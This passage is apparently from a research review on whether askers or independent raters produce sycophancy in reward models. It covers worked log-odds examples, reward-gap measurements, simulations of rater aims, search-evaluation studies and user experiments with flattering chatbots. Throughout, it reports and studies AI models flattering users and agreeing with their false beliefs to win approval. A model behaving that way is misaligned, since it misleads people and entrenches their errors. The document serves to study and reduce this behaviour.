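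In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), participants reported being 13% more likely to use a model again for similar questions after it responded sycophantically. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people discussed three policy topics with one of four versions of an assistant. Participants found the version told to put accuracy before agreement less respectful and less satisfying than the others. The two versions told to be agreeable scored no higher than the default, which suggests people disliked contradiction more than they wanted extra praise. In both studies people judged answers about their own views, so either source could explain the results.

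Self-agreement and deference lead to different choices when the rater and the asker disagree. If the rater believes that sugar causes hyperactivity and the asker calls it a myth, self-agreement favours the answer that contradicts the asker, while deference favours the one that supports the asker. This situation rarely arises under author-coupled labelling, because the rater shares the asker's belief. Self-agreement alone can then teach a reward model to favour answers that agree with the asker.

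When independent raters favour answers that match their own beliefs, the reward model learns to favour those beliefs too. If most of these raters think sugar causes hyperactivity, they will give higher ratings to answers that agree with the worried parent and answers that contradict the sceptic. The tuned model would be less sycophantic in general, since it would no longer agree with every asker, but it would still say that sugar causes hyperactivity.

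Shapira and colleagues suggest that their analysis supports using feedback from explicit rules or other models, which would avoid inheriting human raters' biases. A language model judge has no personal stake in the question, but it may still favour agreement. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that human annotators chose the more sycophantic answer about 50% of the time, while language model judges chose it about 75–85% of the time.

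### One false belief and two sets of raters

An invented example gives a sense of how much the choice of rater could matter. Raters who believe that sugar makes children hyperactive pick the agreeing answer with probability 0.8, and other raters pick it with probability 0.3. The belief is held by 95% of the people who ask the parent's question, but by only 20% of outside raters. The pooled rates are

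$$0.95 \times 0.8 + 0.05 \times 0.3 = 0.775 \quad \text{(askers)}$$

$$0.20 \times 0.8 + 0.80 \times 0.3 = 0.40 \quad \text{(outside raters)}$$

The corresponding log-odds are +1.24 and −0.41. To keep things simple, all agreeing answers have the same score and so do all correcting answers, which makes these log-odds the reward gaps. If the model agreed with the parent 30% of the time before tuning, and β = 1, then a reward model fitted to the askers' choices gives

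$$\frac{0.3 \times e^{1.24}}{0.3 \times e^{1.24} + 0.7} \approx 0.60$$

The same calculation for the outside raters gives about 0.22. Tuning on the askers' ratings doubles the model's sycophancy, while tuning on the outsiders' ratings reduces it by about a quarter.

Nobody has measured these probabilities, and other inputs give less dramatic results. The last two rows of the table change one assumption each.

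| Raters | Share who hold the belief | Share choosing the agreeing answer | Reward gap | Agreement after tuning (30% before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Askers | 95% | 0.775 | +1.24 | 60% |
| Outsiders who mostly reject the belief | 20% | 0.40 | −0.41 | 22% |
| Outsiders who mostly hold the belief | 60% | 0.60 | +0.41 | 39% |
| Outsiders who mostly reject the belief but defer to the asker | 20% | 0.66 | +0.66 | 45% |

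The third row may be more realistic for a popular misconception. With these choice probabilities, outside raters produce a negative reward gap only if fewer than 40% of them hold the belief. Independent labelling should therefore help most with errors common among askers but rare elsewhere, and less with errors nearly everyone makes.

The fourth row adds deference, with believers assumed to pick the agreeing answer with probability 0.9 and everyone else with probability 0.6. Outside raters still produce a smaller gap than askers with the same deference, who would choose the agreeing answer about 89% of the time. But agreement now rises from 30% to 45% even though four in five raters know the parent is wrong.

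The example also assumes that the asker is mistaken. If a patient instead rightly believes that a drug causes an unusual side effect, and 95% of askers and 20% of outsiders know about it, the numbers are the same but the agreeing answer is accurate. Tuning on the outsiders' ratings would then make the model less likely to confirm a true claim, while tuning on the askers' ratings would make it more likely to. Whether independent labelling improves accuracy overall depends on how often askers are wrong about things that outsiders get right, compared with the reverse. The theory covers only prompts with false beliefs, so it can't be used to estimate this.

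### Reward gaps in existing reward models

Shapira and colleagues looked for reward gaps in three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, with about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters. Their prompts came from a test set that Sharma and colleagues built from factual questions. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds a hesitant guess that it can. Other prompts challenge an answer the assistant has given.

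For each prompt, a model generated 64 agreeing answers when instructed to support the user's view and 64 correcting answers when instructed to put accuracy first. The reward models scored the average correcting answer higher on most prompts, but they scored the average agreeing answer higher on roughly 30–40%. That share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

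They next tested whether the gap predicts behaviour, using *best-of-N selection*, which draws N answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. As N grew, the selected answer agreed with the user more often on prompts with a positive gap and less often on prompts with a negative gap. They had measured the gaps on answers from a different model, so this result doesn't merely repeat the measurement. Across all the prompts, a public model tuned with reinforcement learning also agreed with mistaken users more often than it did before tuning. Positive gaps on a minority of prompts can produce an overall rise in agreement if those gaps are large or if the model was initially unsure on those prompts.

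The instructions used to generate the answers may account for part of the gap. An answer written to support the user is likely to sound warmer and more confident, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or tone. Some prompts also fit the theory poorly. In one, the user asks the assistant for its favourite colour and suggests blue, so there is no false belief to correct.

Newer reward models do better but still favour some wrong suggestions. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested each reward model only on questions where it scored the right answer highest when the user made no suggestion. This restriction matters because a user's guess is reasonable evidence when the reward model can't identify the right answer by itself. When the user suggested a wrong answer, four recent reward models favoured it on 24–58% of these questions, and an older one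 did so on 63%. Larger models seemed to do better. Of three trained in the same way, the two with 8 billion parameters favoured the wrong suggestion on 24% and 31% of questions, and the one with 0.6 billion did so on 43%.

A positive reward gap doesn't prove that the raters preferred agreement. Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, and Yao and colleagues found that pretrained language models already favour answers suggested in the prompt. Some of that bias may remain in the reward model whatever the raters chose.

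These measurements also don't compare reward models trained on author-coupled data with ones trained on independent data, so the author-coupling conjecture remains untested. They do show that reward gaps exist and that these gaps affect the outcome of selecting high-scoring answers.

The raters' choices are more direct evidence on the mixed-pair statistic. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how far each answer in three preference datasets agreed with the user's claim. In Anthropic's data, the preferred answer agreed more than the rejected one in 35.5% of comparisons and less in 24.9%, and the rest were ties. The figures were 28.4% and 19.8% for Chatbot Arena, and 15.8% and 14.3% for Community Alignment. Excluding ties, the log-odds that the preferred answer agreed more were about 0.36 for each of the first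 two datasets and 0.10 for Community Alignment.

Many of the claims behind those figures were true. For valid factual claims, the more agreeing answer's win rate exceeded its loss rate by over 14 percentage points in both Anthropic's data and Chatbot Arena, as one would hope. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that a reward model trained on such data may still learn to reward agreement in general, and could then reward agreement with false claims.

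The ordering is consistent with the conjecture, since Community Alignment is only partly author-coupled, but the three collections also differ in their raters, topics, answering models and instructions. On invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, the margin in favour of agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's data, which are both author-coupled, were 20 points apart, while Anthropic's data and Community Alignment differed by less than 6. Isolating the effect of author-coupling would require a crossed design that includes the askers.

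## Simulations that control how closely prompts follow the rater's aims

A simulation can strengthen or weaken the link between the prompt and the rater, which no existing dataset allows. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar built one from Anthropic's 2022 data, which combine helpfulness comparisons with red-teaming ones. In the red-teaming comparisons, the reply that workers rejected counts as the more harmless one. Each comparison therefore has a prompt type (a request for help or a provocation) and an aim (helpfulness or harmlessness). In the original data, the two always match.

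This match between prompts and aims had already caused a problem for Siththaranjan and colleagues, who wanted to study reward models that lack information about the rater's aim. Their first models could infer the aim from the prompt, and scored answers to provocations by harmlessness and all other answers by helpfulness. To break the link, they had GPT-3.5 judge a random half of the comparisons by the opposite aim, using instructions based on those Anthropic gave its workers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used synthetic labels from this source so that each pair of answers had a label for each aim.

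Judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict. Suppose somebody asks how to open a neighbour's locked shed. One answer explains how to pick the lock, and the other declines and suggests ringing the neighbour. A rater who cares about helpfulness may choose the first, while one who cares about harmlessness may choose the second.

One parameter sets the probability that the rater's aim matches the prompt type in the training data. At 0.5, the two are unrelated, as they would be if developers assigned prompts to raters at random. At 0.9, about 1,000 of every 10,000 comparisons are mismatched, as when a rater judges answers to a provocation by their helpfulness. At 1.0, none are mismatched. Reward models are tested on how often they score the preferred answer higher in mismatched cases, where guessing would give 50%.

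### Three ways to use the aim

All three reward models in the experiment receive the aim, the prompt and the answer. The base model takes the aim as an ordinary input, and nothing in its design requires it to use the aim. At 1.0, it can fit the training data equally well without the aim, because the prompt type carries the same information.

The *multihead* model has a shared network that turns the prompt and answer into a list of numbers, called a representation. Two small output layers, the heads, each convert the representation into a score. Helpfulness verdicts train one head and harmlessness verdicts train the other, so the aim always determines which score is used. Because the heads share a representation, the model only has to learn once anything that is useful for both aims, such as whether an answer is on topic.

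The third model adds *adversarial training* to the same structure. An extra classifier tries to guess the aim from the representation, and the shared network learns to make that guess harder:

$$\text{classifier: minimise } L_{\text{aim}} \qquad\qquad \text{shared network: minimise } L_{\text{pref}} - \lambda L_{\text{aim}}$$

Here *L*<sub>pref</sub> is the usual penalty for mispredicting raters' choices, *L*<sub>aim</sub> is the classifier's penalty for wrong guesses, and λ sets the weight on *L*<sub>aim</sub>. The technique is called gradient reversal because it flips the sign of the classifier's training signal before it reaches the shared network.

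The adversarial term is meant to remove traces of the aim that come from the prompt type. When prompts follow aims closely, the helpfulness head trains almost entirely on ordinary requests and may come to rely on features that work only there. Length, for example, is often a sign of thoroughness when the prompt asks for a recipe, but a long answer to a provocation may be a lecture on why the question was wrong. If the representations for the two aims are similar, each head is more likely to work on the other's prompts. However, the shared network may also discard information the heads need, since it is hard to judge whether an answer is harmless without knowing whether the prompt was a provocation.

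The later paper *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also uses an adversary, but for a different purpose. It splits the representation into two parts and reserves one for features that should not affect the reward. The adversary tries to predict the reward from that part, and the model is trained to make the adversary fail.

### Accuracy when the match is complete and when it loosens

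When prompts completely matched the rater's aims, all three models did little better than guessing on mismatched cases. The base model was right 54.9% of the time, and the two structured models 53.8% and 53.5%. These differences are too small to rank the models.

The base model may have failed just because it relied on the prompt and did not use the aim. That explanation doesn't work for the multihead model, which has to use its helpfulness head when the aim is helpfulness. Its low score suggests that what the head learned from ordinary requests generalized poorly to provocations.

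Accuracy recovered as the match between prompts and the rater's aims weakened. The structured models had their largest advantage over the base model when the match was strong but incomplete, and the adversarial term added most at 0.8 and 0.9. This makes sense if structure helps a model learn more from a few mismatched examples, since there are none at 1.0 and the base model already has plenty near 0.5.

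In causal terms, the experiment is mostly about positivity. The aim is recorded in the input, so a flexible enough base model with unlimited data would eventually give the right scores at any setting below 1.0, but at 1.0 positivity fails. The results suggest that a developer whose raters never see certain prompts should start by getting some ratings of those prompts, because none of the three designs made up for the missing ratings.

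The 55% figures look slightly less bad once the noise in the labels is taken into account. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 agreed with the human verdict only 63% of the time when both judged by the same aim. Suppose that each comparison has one true verdict, and that humans and GPT-3.5 make independent errors at the same rate. Agreement of 63% then implies that each is right about 75% of the time:

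$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.63 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx 0.75$$

Under those assumptions, even a perfect reward model would score about 75% against either set of labels, so the results should be compared with 75% rather than 100%. By that standard, the models at 1.0 achieved roughly a fifth of the possible improvement over guessing, which is still a poor result.

### When good qualities come together

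Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's other experiment concerns the answers and uses UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored answers separately for qualities such as truthfulness and instruction-following. If the truthful answers in the training data are nearly always the ones that follow instructions, a reward model cannot easily learn which quality determined the preference.

As the qualities became more correlated in training, accuracy on test data with the same correlation fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%. On shifted data, where the qualities were correlated differently, it fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. The usual check, testing on a held-out part of the dataset, would have shown only the 1.7-point drop, not the 6.7-point drop on shifted data.

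Linear regression has a simple version of the same problem. If two inputs have correlation *c*, the variance of each estimated weight is 1/(1 − *c*²) times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. This factor is 1.3 at a correlation of 0.5, 5.3 at 0.9 and about 50 at 0.99. Errors in the two weights offset each other while the inputs move together, so predictions stay accurate until the inputs stop moving together.

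Nothing in this experiment depends on who asked, so the same problem could arise if strangers rated every answer, but author-coupled labelling could make it worse. If cardiologists choose answers that are both accurate and full of jargon, a reward model may attribute part of their preference for accuracy to the jargon.

### How real askers differ from the simulated ones

The simulation gives its models an advantage by supplying each rater's belief, which developers rarely know. A parent who asks about sugar usually doesn't state whether they believe it causes hyperactivity, so developers have no label for routing the rating to the right head or training an adversarial classifier. Real reward models would then pool the two kinds of rater, as the theory describes.

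The simulation is harsher in another respect. Siththaranjan and colleagues' first models could infer the rater's aim because provocations and requests for help are easy to tell apart. But believers and sceptics may ask about sugar in nearly the same words. Their prompts would then overlap, and a reward model could learn from the sceptics' ratings how sceptics judge answers to the kind of question believers ask. A setting of 1.0 probably matches few real topics outside specialist fields.

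The labels for matched and mismatched cases differ in three ways, which complicates the comparison. The matched verdicts came from human crowdworkers, who wrote the prompts and followed the aim of their own task. The mismatched verdicts came from GPT-3.5, which wrote none of the prompts and judged by the other aim. Some of the recovery at looser settings may therefore come from better prediction of how GPT-3.5 judges, because more of its verdicts entered the training data. A cleaner experiment would have people judge every pair by both aims.

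An aim is also different from a conviction. Anthropic's workers picked harmful replies because their instructions required it, and the same worker could do the other task the next day. The simulation assigns one of two criteria to each comparison, and never gives a person a question they care about followed by a stranger's question. It also doesn't involve false beliefs, so it doesn't test the conjecture of Shapira and colleagues about author-coupled labelling and sycophancy.

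Mismatched cases matter little for a product whose users ask the same kinds of questions as its raters did. Developers can't learn from the simulation how often this will be true.

### Hidden traits and simulated people

Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, also simulate a hidden trait, but theirs affects which language model people choose. A reader who likes brevity may pick a model known for terse summaries and then rate it highly. The simulation uses summaries that 20 models wrote of 48 news articles, and four invented types of user who weigh faithfulness, coverage, clarity and conciseness differently. A parameter sets how strongly a user's type affects the choice of model. The article stays the same whoever reads it, so the simulation doesn't vary who wrote the prompt.

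They then compared ways of recommending a model for each article by measuring regret, the average quality lost by following the recommendation instead of using the best model, with quality on a scale from 0 to 1. A method that used only 2,000 ratings from the biased log had a regret of 0.0128. A method that used only ratings of randomly assigned models had a regret of 0.0170 with 20 ratings and 0.0121 with 200. The 2,000 biased ratings therefore did better than 20 unbiased ones and about as well as 200. Some of these differences could be due to chance. When the log was ten times larger, the second method's regret with 20 ratings was 0.0140 instead of 0.0170, even though that method doesn't use the log.

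Bias in the log seemed to matter more when the user types disagreed more. Jin and Syrgkanis tried a second version in which each type cared almost entirely about its favourite quality and gave credit only for scores close to the top. Regret rose by 0.035 for the method that used only the log and by 0.023 for the one that used only random assignment. The direction fits the two-group formula, in which the shift grows with the difference between the groups' preferences. The second version also made quality harder to predict for every method, so only the difference between the two increases is evidence that bias mattered more.

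In principle, researchers could use language models to simulate the people who ask and rate. They could give each simulated person a belief, have them write questions, and collect their ratings of answers to their own and other people's questions. This crossed design would cost very little to run, but its value depends on whether simulated people hold on to their beliefs as real people do.

Some simulated users don't push back as real users do. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) uses real conversations in which an assistant challenged or endorsed a position the user had stated, and compares the user's next message with a simulated one. Among users who replied, real people pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. One simulator based on a GPT model pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. Its replies depended on whether the assistant was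 right. It disputed 21% of correct challenges and 49% of incorrect ones, compared with 19% and 24% for real users. A parent simulated this way would give up the belief about sugar too easily, and a study that relied on the simulator would underestimate self-agreement. Another GPT-based simulator and two based on Claude came close to real users' sensitivity to being challenged, so the choice of simulator could determine the result.

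Simulated users also change the answers they later rate. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues found that models gave more sycophantic and opinionated replies to simulated users than to people, partly because the simulated users wrote differently. The simulated users shared some of the participants' tastes in text, but their rankings depended far more on where an answer appeared on the screen.

*The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) argues that when researchers compare two conditions by changing a prompt, the change can also alter which person the language model simulates. A model told "you wrote this question" may, for example, simulate a more anxious parent than one told "a stranger wrote this question". The comparison would then mix the effect of authorship with a difference between two simulated populations, which is the confounding that the experiment was supposed to remove.

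The proposed check is to ask the simulated people about traits that the condition could not have affected, such as their education, and compare the answers:

$$\text{distance} = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{z} \big| P(z \mid \text{condition 1}) - P(z \mid \text{condition 2}) \big|$$

If 60% of the simulated askers and 40% of the simulated strangers have a degree, the distance is 0.2, far more than chance would produce in a large sample of real people assigned at random. A distance near zero is weaker evidence, because groups with the same education could still differ in how firmly they believe that sugar makes children hyperactive.

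## Experiments comparing askers with outside judges

Since at least 2000, researchers who evaluate search engines have used real people to study whether askers judge answers better or worse than strangers do. Simulated people can't settle that question. To learn whether a change has improved its results, a search company can ask the people who typed the queries or give the queries to paid assessors. Companies have mostly used assessors because they can't track down the people behind the queries in their logs.

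### Searchers who judged their own queries

Chouldechova and Mease (2013), in *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*, compared askers with outside judges. Over 19 weeks, they invited a large pool of paid assessors in the United States to submit queries from their own Google histories that they had typed for personal reasons, and received 23,530. In six experiments, the researchers then showed assessors a query with two side-by-side lists of ten results and asked which list they would prefer as the person who had typed it. Each query went to its asker and to five other members of the pool, chosen at random. The screen did not show whether a query was the assessor's own, so assessors could recognise their queries only from memory.

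The assessors judged both their own queries and other people's, so the askers and the outside judges were largely the same people. Differences in taste, skill or background therefore can't explain much of the gap between the two sets of judgments, although they could if a company compared its users with hired contractors.

In five of the experiments, Chouldechova and Mease deliberately made a worse list by altering the better one. They assumed that Google's own order is better, on average, than any rearrangement of it. The table describes the changes and gives the smallest number of judgments needed to show that the better list won at the 95% confidence level.

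| Experiment | Better list | Worse list | Askers needed | Outsiders needed | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google's 1st result, then its 12th to 20th | The 1st, then the 42nd to 50th | 19 | 24 | 21% |
| 2 | Google's top ten | The top ten with two results from ranks 2–5 and two from ranks 6–10 swapped | 191 | 322 | 41% |
| 3 | Google's top ten | The top ten with the 11th and 12th results moved up to second and third place | 60 | 60 | 0% |
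| 4 | The better list from experiment 1 | The same list with the 21st result in fifth place | 1,381 | 1,545 | 11% |
| 5 | Top ten for a query of five or more words | Top ten for the same query without its third word | 24 | 43 | 44% |

Askers favoured the better list more strongly than outsiders did in all five experiments, although the difference in experiments 3 and 4 could be due to chance. Each judgment scored 1 for the better list, 0 for no preference and −1 for the worse list. The askers' average score was higher than the outsiders' by between 0.003 and 0.049. The largest difference is equivalent to about 5 in every 100 judges switching from no preference to the better list.

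Such a small lead can still save many judgments. If *m* is the average score and *s* is the standard deviation of the scores, the number of judgments needed is

$$n > \left(\frac{1.96\, s}{m}\right)^2$$

so a modest rise in *m* relative to *s* reduces *n* by much more. In experiment 5, the fall from 43 judgments to 24 means that *m*/*s* was about a third higher for askers.

In experiment 1, the askers' advantage was that they were less likely than outsiders to have no preference, though they chose the wrong list about as often. In experiment 5, they made fewer wrong choices. One query there was "Chase Freedom Mastercard double warranty", and its asker presumably knew how much the missing "Mastercard" mattered.

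Askers might also have preferred whichever list looked familiar, since each had already run their search on Google. Experiment 1 guards against this because neither list included the results Google had originally shown in second to tenth place. Askers did significantly better in that experiment too.

The sixth experiment tested a real change that Google was considering, so nobody knew which list was better. Outside assessors had earlier rated the change poorly, while data from live searches were much closer to neutral. The askers' ratings were also close to neutral. Chouldechova and Mease could not reveal what the change was or publish the live data, and they acknowledge that readers therefore cannot check their argument. If they are right, the outside assessors shared a mistaken idea of what searchers wanted, and hiring more of them would not have corrected it.

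All of this evidence concerns relevance. For someone who searches for why sugar makes children hyperactive, a page that explains the supposed effect may be very relevant. The experiments tested whether askers recognise what they were looking for, not whether they reward false answers. Askers also knew that colleagues would see their queries, and the researchers encouraged them to leave out anything highly personal, which probably removed many of the searches in which people have most at stake.

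### Search studies in which outsiders did nearly as well

Other search studies found it less important for the asker to do the judging. Ellen Voorhees (2000) used data from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations in which assessors write a topic and then judge documents for it. According to *A Comparison of Primary and Secondary Relevance Judgements for Real-Life Topics* (Wakeling, Halvey and colleagues, 2016), Voorhees found that a second assessor often disagreed with the topic's author about individual documents, but these disagreements made no meaningful difference to the evaluation of search systems.

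*Relevance assessment* (Soboroff, Bailey and colleagues, 2008) separated two advantages that askers usually have together, having written the question and knowing the subject. It compared three groups of judges. The first had written the topics and were experts in the task, the second were experts who had not written the topics, and the third were neither. Agreement between the groups was low. The choice of judge changed the scores and rankings of search systems consistently but only slightly, and the researchers concluded that non-experts might be able to stand in for the others, with some caution. They still preferred the topic writers. According to Chouldechova and Mease's account of the study, experts agreed with the topic writers more than non-experts did, so some of the askers' advantage may come from knowing the subject.

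Rankings can stay the same despite a lot of disagreement because random errors tend to cancel out over many judgments. But reward models also use the size of the lead. If outsiders misunderstand a question half the time and then guess, a 90% majority for answer A falls to 70%. Answer A still wins, but its lead drops from 2.20 points to 0.85. If outsiders misread every prompt equally often, developers could make up for much of the loss by tuning harder. But outsiders probably understand a request to sort a list far better than a request to redraft a delicate email, so the lead would shrink most on prompts where the asker's purpose is hardest to see.

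Wakeling and colleagues studied how far outsiders misread real requests. They recruited 20 people, mostly staff and students at the University of Sheffield. Each supplied two searches they had recently done or were about to do, one with a single definite answer and one open-ended. In the laboratory, participants judged 15 web pages for each of their own searches and for each of four belonging to others. For 16 of the searches, the asker and five outsiders all judged the same pages (a crossed design).

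An outsider agreed with the asker 79% of the time on whether a page was relevant, with 84% agreement for searches with a definite answer and 75% for open-ended ones. A majority vote of the five outsiders did no better than an individual, also matching the asker 79% of the time. This would happen if many of the disagreements arose because the outsiders shared a reading of the request that differed from the asker's.

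Outsiders found the work harder than askers did. They took longer per word, looked back at the description of the search more often, and rated their confidence at 5.7 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.3 for askers. They also knew much less about the topics, but outsiders who knew more about a topic, or found it more interesting, agreed with the asker no more than other outsiders did.

These outsiders could read the asker's account, about 86 words long, of what the search was for and what would count as a relevant page. Most raters of chatbot answers have less help, because people seldom explain their questions to a chatbot so fully. The askers may also have judged partly by their written descriptions, as the outsiders did. One asker said in an interview that it was unclear whether to judge by the description or by what they had really wanted. Both factors probably raised agreement, so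 79% is likely to be higher than a stranger would achieve with a short prompt.

Agreement among outside judges is a poor guide to whether they agree with the asker. *Predicting Relevance based on Assessor Disagreement* (2015), which uses assessors' judgments to estimate what search users want, warns that disagreement among outside assessors may not reflect their disagreement with users. *Relevance assessment* and Wakeling's study included the asker's own judgments for comparison, but most datasets with independent labelling do not.

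### What writers know about their own words

Outsiders do much worse when they have to work out what a writer felt. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 123 people in the United States submitted 729 of their own social media posts and marked which of 27 emotions each expressed, or that it was neutral. Six strangers then labelled each post from the same list. Three matched the writer's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these.

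The researchers measured agreement between the writers and the strangers' majority vote with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion. On average across the emotions, strangers who matched the writer found 29% of the cases the writer had marked, and those who differed found 24%. The difference was statistically significant but small compared with the share of cases each group missed.

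A chatbot user's purpose may be easier to infer than the emotion in a post, and so many overlapping labels make disagreement likely. The writers also labelled posts up to a year old, so they may have partly forgotten what they felt. Still, the result suggests that choosing raters who resemble the askers captures only a little of what the askers know, and such raters may also share the askers' misconceptions.

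A small test with coding questions suggests that requests written for one person's needs are also hard for outsiders to judge. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) asked six graduate students which of two answers a described user, such as a beginner, would prefer. The students agreed with one another 94% of the time on ordinary test questions. They agreed less often when the questions had been rewritten to suit the user, but the researchers call that part inconclusive. It had only eight comparisons, the answers were longer, and the researchers had invented the users, so there was no real asker to say which answer was right.

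Some disagreement with askers would remain even if outsiders understood them perfectly, because people don't always repeat their own choices. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a study in which people chose which of two chatbot answers they would rather receive. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same answer 74% of the time when they had first called it much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. So on close comparisons, an outsider who often disagrees with the asker may still match the asker's original choices at least as often as the asker would a few days later. This also makes the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers less alarming.

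### People who rated answers about their own conduct

Most of the evidence against askers as judges comes from experiments on advice and opinion, where an answer can tell people they are wrong. The version of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* published in *Science* in March 2026 reports three such experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States.

In two experiments, Cheng and colleagues gave each participant one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all four posters to be at fault, but GPT-4o had sided with them. Participants, who did not know the forum's verdict, imagined being the poster and read one reply. Half the replies defended the poster's behaviour and half agreed with the forum. Participants rated the replies that defended the poster higher in quality, by 0.64 points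 on a seven-point scale in one experiment and 0.90 in the other.

In the third experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the person's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. People who talked to the first, flattering version rated its quality 0.46 points higher than the other group rated theirs. Judging by the confidence interval, ratings within each group had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If they were roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen person from the flattered group would give a higher rating than one from the other group about 59% of the time.

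The replies also changed what people believed. On a seven-point scale, participants who had discussed their own conflict with the flattering chatbot rated themselves about 1 point more in the right than those who had used the critical one. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends. People rated the quality of the answers after the answers had strengthened or weakened their beliefs, so some may have rated a flattering answer highly because it had persuaded them. The theory of self-agreement doesn't account for this, since it treats the rater's belief as fixed before the answer arrives.

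Only the experiment with imagined disputes had an outside verdict to compare with the ratings. The forum had judged the posters to be at fault, and participants gave lower ratings to replies that agreed with the forum. But forum members judged the posters' conduct and never saw the replies, so a member who thought a poster was in the wrong might still have preferred a gentle reply. In the experiment on real conflicts, nobody else judged the participants' conduct, so a participant who liked the flattering chatbot may well have been in the right.

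The critical chatbot also does not represent a good adviser. It told participants they had behaved badly whatever they described, even though the researchers had deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts. Some participants may have rated it lower because its criticism was unfair. Cheng and colleagues note that their experiments had no neutral condition, partly because readers often took neutral replies as approval.

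The imagined disputes raise a different problem for any claim that ownership causes the bias. Those participants hadn't written the posts or done what the posts described, yet they preferred flattery by at least as much as people who discussed their own lives. The sizes of the two effects can't be compared fairly, because one experiment used a single reply and the other a long chat. Even so, imagining oneself as the asker seems to be enough to produce a preference for flattery. Chouldechova and Mease similarly told their outside assessors to choose as if they had typed the query. When the question is personal, that instruction may give outsiders the asker's bias even though they don't know what the asker knows.

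A similar pattern appears when people discuss politics. Rathje, Ye and colleagues ran three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models (*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, 2025). People preferred chatbots that agreed with them over ones that challenged them, and chose the agreeable ones when given the option. Short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while conversations with a disagreeable one had the opposite effect. People saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Raters told to choose the less biased answer might therefore choose the one that shares their bias.

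Rathje and colleagues also found that the agreeable chatbots' one-sided choice of facts accounted for the change in people's attitudes, while their validation accounted for people's enjoyment. If ratings mostly follow enjoyment, a warm answer could get a good rating even if it presented facts from both sides. A reward model would learn to score such answers higher only if its training data contained them.

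The wording of the rating question may also matter. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people talked to a chatbot that reinforced their opinion, opposed it or gave a balanced view. They trusted the reinforcing and balanced chatbots more than the opposing one, which fits Naveed and Fain's results. Yet they often described the opposing chatbot as reasoning better, and some changed their minds. A developer who asked these participants which chatbot they trusted would have collected different preferences from one who asked which argued best.

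In most of these experiments, each rater had used only one kind of chatbot, whereas preference data usually come from people who read two answers side by side. Experiments with a separate group for each chatbot can't show whether seeing a critical answer next to a flattering one would make the flattery obvious or make the criticism hurt more.

### Whether outsiders mark flattery down

Independent labelling would reduce sycophancy only if outsiders noticed unwarranted agreement and disliked it. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, found that outsiders often don't notice it. The researchers had GPT-5.6 reply to Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice, using its default manner, then the role of a close friend and that of a therapist. Across the full set of about 9,000 replies, GPT-5.6 accepted the poster's explanation of events more often as a friend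 than as a therapist, by 13 percentage points. As a therapist, it more often suggested another way to see the situation.

For 30 of the posts, 94 people who had not written them read the replies and looked for specific behaviours, including agreement with the poster's account and moral judgments. By majority vote, they detected 18 of the 30 (60%) instances of endorsement that two clinically trained judges had both marked. They rated the friend's replies 2.87 out of 4 for helpfulness and the therapist's 2.78, a difference too small to matter by the standard the researchers had set in advance.

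These outsiders neither rewarded endorsement much nor penalised it, so a reward model trained on their ratings would probably learn little about the difference between endorsing and non-endorsing replies. Their ratings and those from Cheng and colleagues' experiments don't show that askers like flattery more than outsiders do, because the outsiders, unlike Cheng and colleagues' participants, were comparing replies that were all supportive in tone. Even the trained judges agreed only moderately about endorsement, with a kappa of 0.40. Part of the difficulty is that a poster may have been treated badly, in which case agreeing with them is appropriate.

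Outsiders with expertise and time may judge answers to factual questions better than askers do. In 2024, Chiang and colleagues had experts relabel a sample of Chatbot Arena votes. The experts didn't know which models had written the answers and were told to check facts with a search engine. They agreed with the visitors who had asked the questions 72–83% of the time, and with each other 79–90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the gap to visitors who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. The models they compared are several generations old, and errors in current models' answers may be harder for both groups to spot.

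That comparison changes several things at once. The experts knew more, were told to check the answers and had a reason to take their time, whereas visitors could vote after a glance. Visitors given the same instructions might have caught many of the same errors. In some of the remaining disagreements, the visitor may have known better what the question was for. *Large language models can accurately predict searcher preferences* (2023) points out that when two sources of search labels agree 80% of the time, either could be wrong in the other 20%.

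### Knowing what was meant and knowing what is true

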